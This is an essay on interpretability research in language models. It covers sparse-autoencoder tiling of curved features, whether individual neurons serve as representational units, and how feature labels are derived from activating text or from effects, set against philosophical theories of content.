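If the latents are unit vectors evenly spaced around a unit circle, the largest L1 norm needed to reconstruct a point on the circle is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Each additional latent reduces the L1 penalty, but by less and less. The number of latents on the circle therefore reflects how finely the dictionary tiles it, which depends on the dictionary's size and the weight of the penalty.

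Tiling can also distort the rest of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues modelled an SAE that assigns each latent to the feature where it lowers the loss most. In one simulation, one common feature could keep absorbing latents, while every other feature needed only one. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so counting each latent as a feature would have overestimated the number more than thirtyfold.

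SAEs trained on real networks may not behave this way. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs in the experiments stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. The points on GPT-2's circle of days vary like this, since the radius reflects an intensity. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs trained on real networks use too many latents on curves.

A later case suggests that some tilings are stable. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must compute how many characters the line already contains, but it receives only tokens. The team averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

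Ten latents covered this curve in overlapping ranges. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two were usually active at once. Their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them, so the ten latents could closely reconstruct all 150 averages. Removing the six dimensions mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break. Substituting in the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, which shows that the model uses the curve.

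Dictionaries of three sizes tiled the curve in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling. But some latents did split. Three were active over roughly the same range of counts, though one was more active on long lines and another near the end of the line. So a larger dictionary may add distinctions of a different kind without dividing the curve more finely.

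### Several valid bases for one shape

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that curved features should lead different SAEs to learn different latents. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each active curve or surface. An SAE can *capture* a shape with a small, fixed group of latents that together span the subspace containing it. It can also *tile* the shape with latents that are each active in one region. *Dilution* falls between these two cases, with many overlapping latents jointly representing the shape and no small group sufficing.

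Many different pairs of directions span the same plane, and each could capture the same circle. A tiling can also start anywhere on the circle. If the data fill the circle evenly, rotating all the latents by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity. Two runs could therefore find different latents that both describe the circle correctly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that some disagreement between runs naturally results from describing a shape as a list of directions.

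Their evidence comes from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they found curved arrangements for days, colours, years and other quantities. They trained SAEs of five designs on this layer. Reconstructing a curve well took many more latents than its subspace had dimensions, which is characteristic of dilution. For years, most SAEs had latents for the decade and latents for the final digit, each of the latter active once every ten years. Such an SAE represents 1987 with one latent for "the 1980s" and another for "ends in 7", whereas a simple tiling would have a latent for the years around 1987.

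Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs of different designs and found that the directions of individual latents aligned only weakly, but the patterns of activity on a given curve aligned strongly. This fits the argument, as does the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents occupy subspaces that recur from run to run. But Bhalla and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the seed, so the differences in design may explain some of the weak alignment.

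The argument is strongest for a shape without landmarks. If the days instead cluster at seven corners, an L1 penalty favours seven latents aimed at the corners, which need a total activity of 1 for each day, over seven aimed at the gaps, which need 1.11. Different runs should then agree. The start of a line may similarly act as a landmark and explain why dictionaries agree on the character curve. Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as covering a curved shape with flat patches, and their theorem implies that separate runs will find nearly the same patches if its conditions hold. Runs therefore don't have to disagree just because a shape is curved, although the SAEs they trained on Pythia-160M had reconstruction errors too large for the theorem to apply.

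If several tilings of a curve or subspace are equally good, better training could not reveal which latents are the network's own vehicles. The curve or subspace itself would be a better candidate for the vehicle, because every good tiling has to reproduce it.

### Directions, distances and nominal codes

A shape in activation space is only one alternative to a direction. In *Representation in LLMs*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that researchers should not expect a network to have a single kind of vehicle, or a single format for their contents. Language models have directions that stand for features, and also distances between activations, which attention can use. Some of their codes are purely nominal, meaning that relations between the vehicles correspond to nothing in the world. Under some methods of numbering tokens, for example, two words with neighbouring numbers may have nothing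 in common.

Distances need a restriction that directions seem not to need. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of activations at each layer, and each pair has a distance, an angle and any number of other relations. Some of these will match relations in the world by chance. If a match were enough for representation, the network would contain a great many vehicles, most of them useless for explaining its behaviour. Mallory therefore holds that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation exploits it. He gives recurrent networks, an older design that compresses the text so far into one vector, as a contrasting case. They have no operation that compares the vectors of separate words, so the distances between those vectors represent nothing for the network.

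Haiku's line-breaking shows such an operation at work. An attention head compares two positions by transforming their activations and taking a dot product. Suppose that the model stored the current count *i* and the line width *k* as lengths along one line. The dot product would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which has no peak when the line is nearly full. If the two numbers are instead angles *a* and *b* on a circle, a head can rotate the first by a fixed amount *δ*, and the dot product becomes

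cos(*a* + *δ* − *b*)

This is greatest when the width is ahead of the count by *δ*. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. The similarity between the vectors for counts and widths was at most about 0.25 before the transformation, and close to 1 afterwards for widths slightly greater than the count. The relation between the two activations therefore affects what the model does next, and qualifies as a vehicle by Mallory's standard.

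GPT-2's circle of days is a less certain case. The circle mirrors the order of the week, which makes it analogue in Mallory's sense, but the failed arithmetic gives no evidence that GPT-2 uses that order. It might still do so in another task. This assessment relies on distinguishing structural from analogue representations, which Maley rejects in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, arguing that structural representations are nothing more than analogue ones. Mallory replies that adding dimensions to a medium does not add the operations needed to use them. By that reasoning, the plane containing Mistral's circle has both angle and radius, but a format for days includes the radius only if some operation on days is sensitive to it.

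### One vehicle or seven

A mercury thermometer is normally counted as one vehicle with many possible states, and nobody supposes that it contains a separate vehicle for each temperature. Haiku's character curve invites the same treatment, because the other ways of counting it give very different answers:

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Curves | 1 |
| Dimensions that capture 95% of the variance | 6 |
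| Latents that tile the curve | 10 |
| Character counts studied | 150 |

The number of states on the curve again depends on the tolerance, meaning how far apart two states must be to count as different. Probes that read the count after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters, so a later component with the same accuracy could not reliably tell a count of 42 from 43. If the tolerance is ten characters, the curve has about 15 states. The representation also becomes sharper over the next few layers, which would raise the number of distinguishable states without adding a curve.

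For the days of the week, seven is a more plausible answer. The number depends on how the network uses the positions. Their geometry isn't enough to settle it, because the five unrelated features in the toy model of superposition also pointed to the corners of a regular polygon.

A single operation that worked for every day, such as rotating any position by two sevenths of a turn to add two days, would favour counting one vehicle. Separate machinery for "two days from Monday", "two days from Tuesday" and so on would favour counting seven. The interventions on Mistral measured only how the scores of the possible answers changed, and either mechanism could produce the same changes.

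Meaningful positions between the days would also favour counting one vehicle. The points for "very early on Monday" are suggestive, but their location doesn't show that later layers use the difference. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday and found that the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Two separate labels could produce the same result if one grew weaker as the other grew stronger. An intermediate position that made the model treat the time as around midnight would be better evidence, because neither label means that. If every intermediate position had the same effect as the nearest day, it would be better to count seven vehicles.

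Seven independent vehicles should also be able to occur in combination, at least most of the time. But on a circle of radius 1, the positions for Monday and Wednesday add up to 1.25 times the position for Tuesday, so within the plane the two days together can't be distinguished from a strong Tuesday. If later layers could recover both days from one activation, the network would have to be using dimensions outside the circle's plane.

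These tests may give different results for different parts of one network. One component might rotate the whole circle to add days, while another responds only to Friday. A representationalist who says the network has a state meaning "it is Friday" would then have to identify that state with a region of the circle, because the whole circle doesn't mean Friday. The component that responds to Friday would set the edges of that region, and another such component with a different threshold could set them elsewhere.

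## Whether neurons are the network's own units

A component that responds only to Friday might be a single neuron. Neurons are good candidates for representational vehicles because the network's designers fix how many there are, and nobody has to train a dictionary to find them. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to interpret than most interpretability researchers had assumed. For several years, most of them thought that superposition made neurons useless as units of meaning.

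### How the nonlinearity singles out neurons

An engineer can't rotate the neurons of a feed-forward block as freely as the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. If the engineer first rotates these inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0. The ReLU leaves both values unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The network now computes something different, and no change to the later weights can correct this for every input. The engineer can still reorder or rescale ReLU neurons, but neither changes how many there are.

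Axes like these form a *privileged basis*, a term that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses for axes that the architecture encourages features to line up with. The architecture does not guarantee this alignment. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more readable explanations than neurons did. By contrast, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in small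 networks trained on artificial, clustered data, a substantial fraction of the neurons came to specialise, many of them responding mainly to inputs from one cluster.

Neurons also have an advantage over SAE latents. A feed-forward block adds this to the residual stream (leaving out any constant bias):

*m* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *h*₁ is the first neuron's activation and *w*₁ is a fixed vector in the network's weights. The formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but its directions and values come from the network itself, and there is no reconstruction error.

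### Small circuits of neurons

If features correspond to neurons, a few neurons should be enough to explain a simple behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this with circuits, which are small sets of units that account for what a model does on a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, a model should prefer "like" to "likes". They set every unit outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the preference remained. They also set the units inside the circuit to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

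In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, matching circuits of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the feed-forward block's output *m* instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from *m*. Since *m* is a linear function of the activations, it contains no information that they lack, so the difference must come from the choice of units. This is good evidence that the neuron axes matter, although the activations also offer more units to choose from (14,336 per layer, versus 4,096 for *m*).

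Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They manually picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | English only; several languages; Washington, D.C. |
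| State | 6 | English only; several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | all mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

Changing the activity of five of the groups, all except the "state" group, changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting just one neuron from the "say a capital" group usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

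So individual neurons can have a clear causal role. But no neuron in the table means just "Dallas", and the neurons in the "capital" group respond to overlapping but not identical things.

### One main job per neuron

Nick Cammarata, who helped propose the original example of superposition, argues that the idea was a mistake from the start. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) because no later neuron reads the combination.

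Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained the model with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, the smaller versions should instead have represented unrelated things with the same neuron. An SAE's latents also become more specific as its dictionary grows, but the experimenter chooses the dictionary's size, whereas the change in these neurons is a change in the network itself.

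Cammarata's figures for language models concern neuron *poles*. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. The first, the gate, passes through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0.

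Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs developed those responses through a series of related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. A researcher who saw only the neuron after training might conclude that the network had combined its inputs arbitrarily.

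However, counting poles separately makes neurons look more specialized. Suppose a neuron's positive pole detects Colorado and its negative pole detects recipes. Although each pole detects only one thing, the neuron detects two and adds opposite vectors to the residual stream for them. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, four features shared two dimensions in this way. A high proportion of poles that detect only one thing therefore doesn't rule out the simplest kind of superposition, unless the two poles of a neuron usually detect related things.

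Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

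They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes, by which earlier components had driven the neuron and how later components used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues tested the accuracy of their neuron descriptions by giving them to another language model. Using a description, the model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as loose as "American places" might pass it for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73%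 of the damage that such a replacement could possibly repair.

### Two men called John

A neuron that served two unrelated features in superposition would add both to the residual stream whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for such double contributions by examining what neurons add as well as what activates them. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

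Their best example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the output towards "John", although it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron when judged by these inputs alone. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

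Either the inputs or the output could determine what the neuron represents. The number of vehicles is the same either way, since one neuron is active in both cases. The answer affects whether that vehicle has one content or two, and so whether it gives any support to superposition.

Other neurons seem to mix concepts for the same reason. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compares sentences that share a word but not its meaning, such as "bank" in finance and "bank" beside a river, with sentences that share a meaning but use different words. Across 407 words with several senses, sharing the word made neuron activity more similar than sharing the meaning did in all nine language models tested. A neuron that is active for both kinds of bank may therefore represent only the word.

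This removes some of the evidence for superposition, but it also makes neurons less useful as vehicles for concepts. Fewer than 1% of neurons responded very differently to the two senses of a word. In GPT-2, a classifier given only neurons with no preference between senses identified the word about 85% of the time but the sense only 42% of the time, which is close to guessing. The few selective neurons did affect the model's predictions. Switching off those selective for one sense raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Switching off those selective for the other sense had a weaker effect, at 0.55.

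### How many neurons each token needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied to Goodfire within weeks. It took the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they use the same feed-forward blocks for every token.

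| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Some of that increase is due to depth. The smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, and the number needed per layer rose from about 780 to 4,600. Larger models also start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise in loss is smaller in absolute terms, which makes the test slightly stricter for them.

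These figures don't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because each of 286,000 neurons could still have a single function. But they make it hard to treat the active neurons as a list of what the model represents at a given moment. SAEs usually approximate an activation with a few dozen latents, which is far fewer than the neuron counts, though the comparison is rough because SAEs leave out part of the activation and the neuron counts depend on the loss budget. Either the model represents thousands of things at each layer for every token, or many neurons contribute to representing each thing.

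The results from mixture-of-experts models may also not carry over to dense ones. Cammarata found neurons in the two kinds of model about equally clean, but *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found much less polysemanticity in the neurons of mixture-of-experts models and proposed treating a whole expert as the unit of interpretation. Part of the difference could come from the router. A neuron that could respond to many things will look selective if the router only sends it one kind of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. That check didn't include the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

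Goodfire's 92.2% also excludes the shared expert, a block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than the 7.8% the headline figure implies. However, ranking all the active neurons together would have kept the model within the same budget with 12%.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It therefore responds to one thing under a strict threshold but several related things under a lenient one. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on this threshold and on what is treated as one thing, but argues that *why* things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable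 for someone who wants to understand the network, but counting contents still requires making both choices.

The low-activation range is also where neurons are hardest to describe. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which is a good reason to concentrate on those, but it doesn't make the rest irrelevant. An average rise in loss of 2.9% is small, but it could include a large rise on a few tokens, and thousands of weak activations can add up to something that none of them represents alone.

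*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. They ask whether the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. The same neuron can pass one test and fail another. The paper argues that only two conditions make a unit monosemantic: it must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Short descriptions and accurate detection, which supply several of Goodfire's headline figures, would then be at most evidence of monosemanticity. The work on circuits and modes comes closer to the first condition. The second depends on a level of detail that somebody has to choose, so a neuron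 for cars in general could meet it for one purpose but not for another.

The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, prompts that contain a new pattern for the model to learn, and "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour. A neuron that has one function on ordinary text could have a second function on text like this. A small sample could easily miss a second function, as the Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode shows.

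### From single neurons to whole contents

Even if each neuron represented only one thing, it would remain unclear how many neurons make up the vehicle for one content. In the Dallas example, "capital" might have one vehicle made of six neurons or six vehicles with related contents. The candidate neurons also depended on the threshold for inclusion. Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose estimated influence was at least 0.5% of the total score for the model's five most likely next tokens, and a lower threshold would have included more. They describe the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation and call for a principled way to group them. Mace raises the same difficulty about populations of cells in the brain.

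One could group neurons by what they do together. If suppressing any two of the six "capital" neurons has the same effect as suppressing any other two, the group is behaving as one vehicle with spare capacity. If suppressing each pair causes a different error, there is more reason to count several vehicles. Steering the whole group at once can't distinguish these cases.

Practical tests support the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine weak evidence from many units, so it would be expected to do better if the relevant information is spread over more neurons than the researchers selected. Its advantage might also come from the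 labels alone.

### Why clean neurons don't divide the residual stream

The neurons of a feed-forward block all write to a residual stream that is usually narrower than the block. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and a stream of 768 dimensions. Different patterns of neuron activity can therefore add the same vector. For example, the stream receives (1, 1) for a red square whether one neuron adds (1, 0) for red and another adds (0, 1) for square, or a single neuron adds (1, 1) for the combination.

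If we counted two vehicles in the stream in the first case because two neurons produced its state, the count would depend on the stream's past and could make no difference to what the network does next. That fits badly with Fodor's reason for counting parts, which is that each part of a thought can play a role in later reasoning.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a model near full capacity to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among its feed-forward neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. VPD, a method for dividing a network's computation into components, also yielded fewer active components in the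 feed-forward blocks than there were neurons. If Linsefors is right, Goodfire could be correct about neurons, but the stream would remain as hard to divide as before.

In their first study, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. A vector for "John" added to the stream early is therefore likely to mean much the same later on. This helps us decide when the same vehicle has occurred again, but it doesn't show how to split a stream vector that thousands of neurons have contributed to.

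The neurons that read from the stream might supply the missing axes, since each responds to a fixed direction in it. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers, which gives a definite list of reading directions. But a neuron that detects red squares could read red and square as two features and add them, or read a single feature that combines them, and its weights could be the same either way. Attention heads also read from the stream, and in the basic transformer design they compare positions using dot products, which don't change if both vectors undergo the same rotation. The heads therefore don't pick out individual axes, although they carry all the information that a transformer moves from one word to another.

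## Reading a feature's content from what activates it or from what it does

Even if researchers agreed on how to divide a network's state into parts, they would still have to work out what each part represents. They can look at the inputs that activate a part or at its effects later in the network. These two methods can give different answers, as with the neuron that was active for both a password-cracking tool and an evangelist but promoted "John" in both cases. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether a state's content depends on what causes it or on how the rest of the system uses it.

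### Labels from activating text

Most labels for latents are written automatically from text that activates them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a close relative of the SAE. The researchers run the network on about 37 million tokens and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they collect up to ten passages around its highest values, with up to 50 tokens before each peak and 20 after. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description. In a separate call, the model gets the description and a mixture of passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the latent. Its accuracy is the label's detection score.

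*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two other scores, fuzzing and simulation. In fuzzing, researchers mark particular tokens in a passage, and the model classifies whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activations, and researchers measure how well the predictions correlate with the real values. Simulation takes much more compute.

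A label can score well even if its scope is wrong, as "American places" might for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that labels that are slightly too broad can still score well on both detection and fuzzing. Labels that are slightly too narrow do well on a different test, in which a model writes new examples from the label and researchers check whether those examples activate the latent. The choice of score can therefore determine whether "Colorado" or "American places" rates higher.

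### Labels from effects

To label a latent by its effects, researchers start from its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds when it is active. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first uses only the network's weights. A language model's last step is to multiply its final vector by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The team applied this step to the latent's direction and noted which tokens scored highest and lowest. In the second method, called steering, they held the latent at a high value while the network read 32 random passages, and recorded which tokens' logits changed most. With both methods, a language model then turned the list of tokens into a description.

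The researchers tested how well each label described a latent's causes and its effects. To test causes, a model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. To test effects, the researchers amplified one of three latents while the network continued openings such as "I think", and a judge tried to identify which set of continuations matched the label. Labels based on activating text usually did better on the test of causes, and labels based on effects usually did better on the test of effects, often by large margins of up to 15–30%. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests.

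The team also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. The labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, the effect-based label was more general or the two labels described different aspects of one role. In another example, a latent was active on text about business competition and promoted the concept of war. It seems to promote phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but this is clear only from looking at both what activates it and what it does.

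Some latents never activate on the text that researchers search, so the usual procedure gives them no label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts based on the effects of such latents and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in feed-forward layers. In most of these cases, one token from the effect-based lists was enough to activate the latent.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, develop a fuller account using only the weights. They treat a latent as a pair of directions, one from the encoder and one from the decoder. They predict which tokens activate the latent by comparing the encoder direction with the network's input vectors for tokens, and which tokens it promotes by comparing the decoder direction with the output vectors. They also pass the decoder direction through the next layer's attention weights to see whether the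 latent changes what a position attends to or how much attention that position receives.

Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and had similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Only 24% of latents in Gemma-2 2B and 26% in Gemma-2 9B passed when judged by the tokens they promote. These shares don't measure how many latents are meaningful, because they depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median values for one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents in early layers matched input tokens and latents in late layers matched output tokens, so a researcher who compared latents only with input tokens or only with output tokens would miss most of the semantic latents at one end of the network.

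Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by ablation, setting a latent to zero on the text that activated it most. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable latent did. Removing latents whose weights suggested a specialised role in attention also changed attention far more than removing comparable latents did. Such a latent can have a clear function that no list of words describes.

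Different ways of measuring a feature's effects can disagree. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 that is active on the word "primary". Comparing its direction with the output vectors also suggests that it promotes "primary", because this comparison skips all the layers in between. But when Arad and colleagues amplified the latent strongly, the network wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 did promote "hair" and related words, although none of the tokens that activated it most were among them. Few latents scored well both for matching the input and for changing the output as predicted from the weights.

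### Accurate labels with little behind them

The texts found to activate a unit most depend on which dataset researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes this problem in an early language model. A unit's top examples could suggest a clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. A label based on either dataset might fit its own examples well but would not be a reliable guide to everything that activates the unit.

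Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred.

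Without that control, even a random network receives the same vector whenever the same word occurs. Its later activations keep some trace of the word, so an SAE can find a latent for it. In one untrained network, a latent was active on the word "papers". The automatic label connected it with written documents such as academic papers and court documents, but the text that activated it most strongly was about abrasive papers coated with alumina. The language model that wrote the label added a meaning that the untrained network could not have learned.

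Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks were mostly active on one or a few particular tokens. In later layers of trained networks, more latents were active across many different tokens, and some of those still had accurate labels. Average scores didn't show this difference, and Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues could distinguish a trained network from a random one by comparing retrained SAEs, because few latents from the random network recurred across runs.

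Labels can also overstate what a latent in a trained network detects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Other researchers had taken such differences as evidence of "reasoning features". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences and inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. Some of these increases were small, but in the main experiments 23 to 66% of latents showed large increases.

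The team tested 248 of the remaining latents by prompting another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write two kinds of counterexample: texts without any reasoning that still activated the latent strongly, and paraphrases of reasoning that left it almost inactive. None of the 248 met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing. Ma and colleagues caution that reasoning may still be spread over many latents, or that a single latent may mix reasoning with wording.

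### Causes, consumers and mistakes

These experiments raise an old philosophical problem. If a latent is active on a recipe that begins "Let's break down", it could represent reasoning and misrepresent the recipe, or it could accurately represent that kind of opening. A list of the texts that activate the latent doesn't show which of these interpretations is right.

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske gave a more careful version in which a state's content depends on the information it carries about the world, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Researchers do something similar when they label a latent by the text that activates it.

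The main difficulty with reading a latent's content from what activates it is the disjunction problem. Suppose a latent is active on text about dogs and sometimes on text about wolves. If its content includes everything that activates it, the latent seems to represent *dogs or wolves*, so we can't call its activation on wolf text a mistake. Counting every cause as part of the content would make error impossible, but a representation has to be capable of being wrong.

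Dretske first replied that the content is fixed during a learning period, before mistakes begin. That is hard to apply to a language model, whose training text probably mentioned both dogs and wolves. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske instead connected content with function. A state has the function of indicating dogs if learning gave it its role in producing behaviour because it indicated dogs, and its activation by a wolf is then a mistake. In this version, content depends partly on how the system uses the state.

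Ruth Millikan's consumer theory, presented in *Biosemantics* (1989), bases a state's content mainly on how the state is used. The content is the condition that must hold if the systems that use the state are to perform their function in the normal way. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but the snap feeds it only if the thing is food, so on this theory the frog's state represents food. Most occurrences of a state could even be errors, as long as the correct ones explain why the system came to use it.

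Training selects a language model's weights for how well they predict the next token, so one natural way to apply Millikan's theory is to ask when the later layers' response to a latent improves prediction, and why training produced that response. On this view, the "papers" latent in the untrained network has no content, because no process has shaped the later layers to use the information it carries about which word occurred. A purely informational theory would still give the latent content because it carries that information.

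Ma and colleagues showed that the reasoning latents don't detect reasoning reliably, which is a good reason to reject the labels for practical purposes. A consumer theorist would also want to know how later layers use these latents, but the available evidence doesn't support the reasoning interpretation there either. Amplifying three of them never improved accuracy on two sets of difficult questions and usually reduced it, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on science questions. However, Ma and colleagues don't regard this kind of steering as a reliable test, because simple interventions on wording can raise scores on these benchmarks without engaging any reasoning mechanism.

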